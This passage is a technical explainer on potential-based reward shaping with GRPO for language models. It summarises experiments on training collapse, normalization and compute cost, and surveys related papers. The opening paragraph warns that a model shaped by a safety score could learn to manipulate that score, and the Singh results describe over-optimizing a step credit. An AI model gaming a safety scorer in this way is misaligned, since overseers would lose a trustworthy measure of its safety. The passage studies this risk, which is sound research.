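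Some methods credit each step with only its own reward, without adding the later ones. The sum then never telescopes, so a step that raises the potential is still rewarded in full even if a later step lowers it again. With a safety score as the potential, training would favour steps that make the text look safer. This may be useful, but it is a new objective, and the theorem does not rule out the model learning to manipulate the score.

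### Tests with GRPO

Wang's household-chore experiment used step rewards of this last kind. The potential was the accuracy of the model's prediction of its next observation, and each step's shaping reward was 0.1 times the change in accuracy. Completing the chore earned 10. Over a whole attempt, the shaping rewards could add up to between -0.1 and 0.1. A policy that maximized the total reward could therefore give up at most 0.2 of the other rewards, equivalent to a drop of two percentage points in the success rate.

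The models still stopped completing chores, because GRPO normalized the individual step rewards and never used their total over an attempt. Wang points out that the theorem would not have applied anyway, since the potential depended on the model's own predictions and the final potential was not zero.

Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse, but Wang found no benefit from the shaping. With that change, the model completed 51.6% of chores with the prediction reward and 52.6% without it. Each figure comes from a single run.

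Other repairs were less successful. Normalizing the prediction reward separately prevented the collapse, but the models completed only 27.9% and 32.1% of chores in the final evaluation, less than matching models without the reward. Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed led to a completion rate of 39.6%. Lowering the coefficient to zero worked only if it happened early, and no intervention restored a model that had already collapsed. One run continued for 70 steps after its collapse before Wang removed the division, and its success rate stayed at zero in all 11 later checks. Designers using step rewards with GRPO should choose the normalization before training starts.

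A better potential doesn't necessarily justify the extra computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the model's chance of solving a mathematics problem as the potential, which is close to the ideal baseline. They estimated this chance by cutting each response at five points, sampling four continuations from each point and counting how many reached the correct answer. They credited each segment with the change in this estimate and added that credit to the response's ordinary advantage.

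After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and was 14.3 points more accurate. With equal training time, it led by 7.8 points. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced these leads to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

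In a separate test with equal numbers of updates, small weights on the step credit left accuracy within 3 points of ordinary GRPO, while a weight of 5 lowered it by 12.4 points. Even as accuracy fell, the credit still pointed almost exactly in the direction of higher expected accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that training over-optimized the credit.

Neither study used a safety score as the potential. Estimating the probability of a safe ending by sampling continuations would take a similarly large amount of compute, and for agents it would mean carrying out many partial attempts. A trained safety scorer would take less compute, but its errors would affect the reward at every step.

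### When neutral shaping is useful

Invariance is useful for hints and progress signals that should not become goals. A coding agent might learn faster if it gets credit for reproducing a bug before trying to fix it. If that credit were an ordinary bonus, the agent could collect it without ever fixing a bug. If the final potential is zero and the credit is summed to the end of the attempt, an agent that stops after reproducing the bug loses the credit.

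Several recent designs use potential-based shaping. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses an estimate of progress as the potential, alongside a bonus for completing the task. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on predictions of how much text is still to come. This would give a model feedback on length at every token without making short answers a goal. Standard GRPO uses only the total reward for each response, so this feedback would cancel out.

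The two sources that discuss changing potentials appear to disagree about whether the guarantee survives when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that it does, while *Length Value Model* states that it no longer applies directly and recommends a fixed potential. A change is safe if the shaping terms still telescope, which requires the potential subtracted on leaving a state to be the same number that the agent received on entering it. Updating the scorer between batches meets this requirement as long as one version scores the whole response. Updating it partway through a response leaves a remainder that can differ between responses.

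*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) extends the guarantee to intrinsic rewards, such as bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states. The original theorem does not cover these rewards because they often come from trainable functions and depend on more than the current state. The researchers prove invariance for a wider class of functions and give two methods for converting intrinsic rewards into a form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The basic idea is to give the agent bonuses during an attempt and subtract their total at the end. If GRPO uses one reward per response, the bonuses and the subtraction cancel within that reward, so they have no effect on training.

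*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalization among the features of modern training that can affect whether the guarantees of potential-based shaping hold. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains models to write computer-checked proofs, describes an ideal potential that rises as long as a proof contains no errors and collapses at the first mistake. Because the true potential is unknown, the paper treats this ideal as a guide to what useful step rewards look like and claims no formal guarantee.
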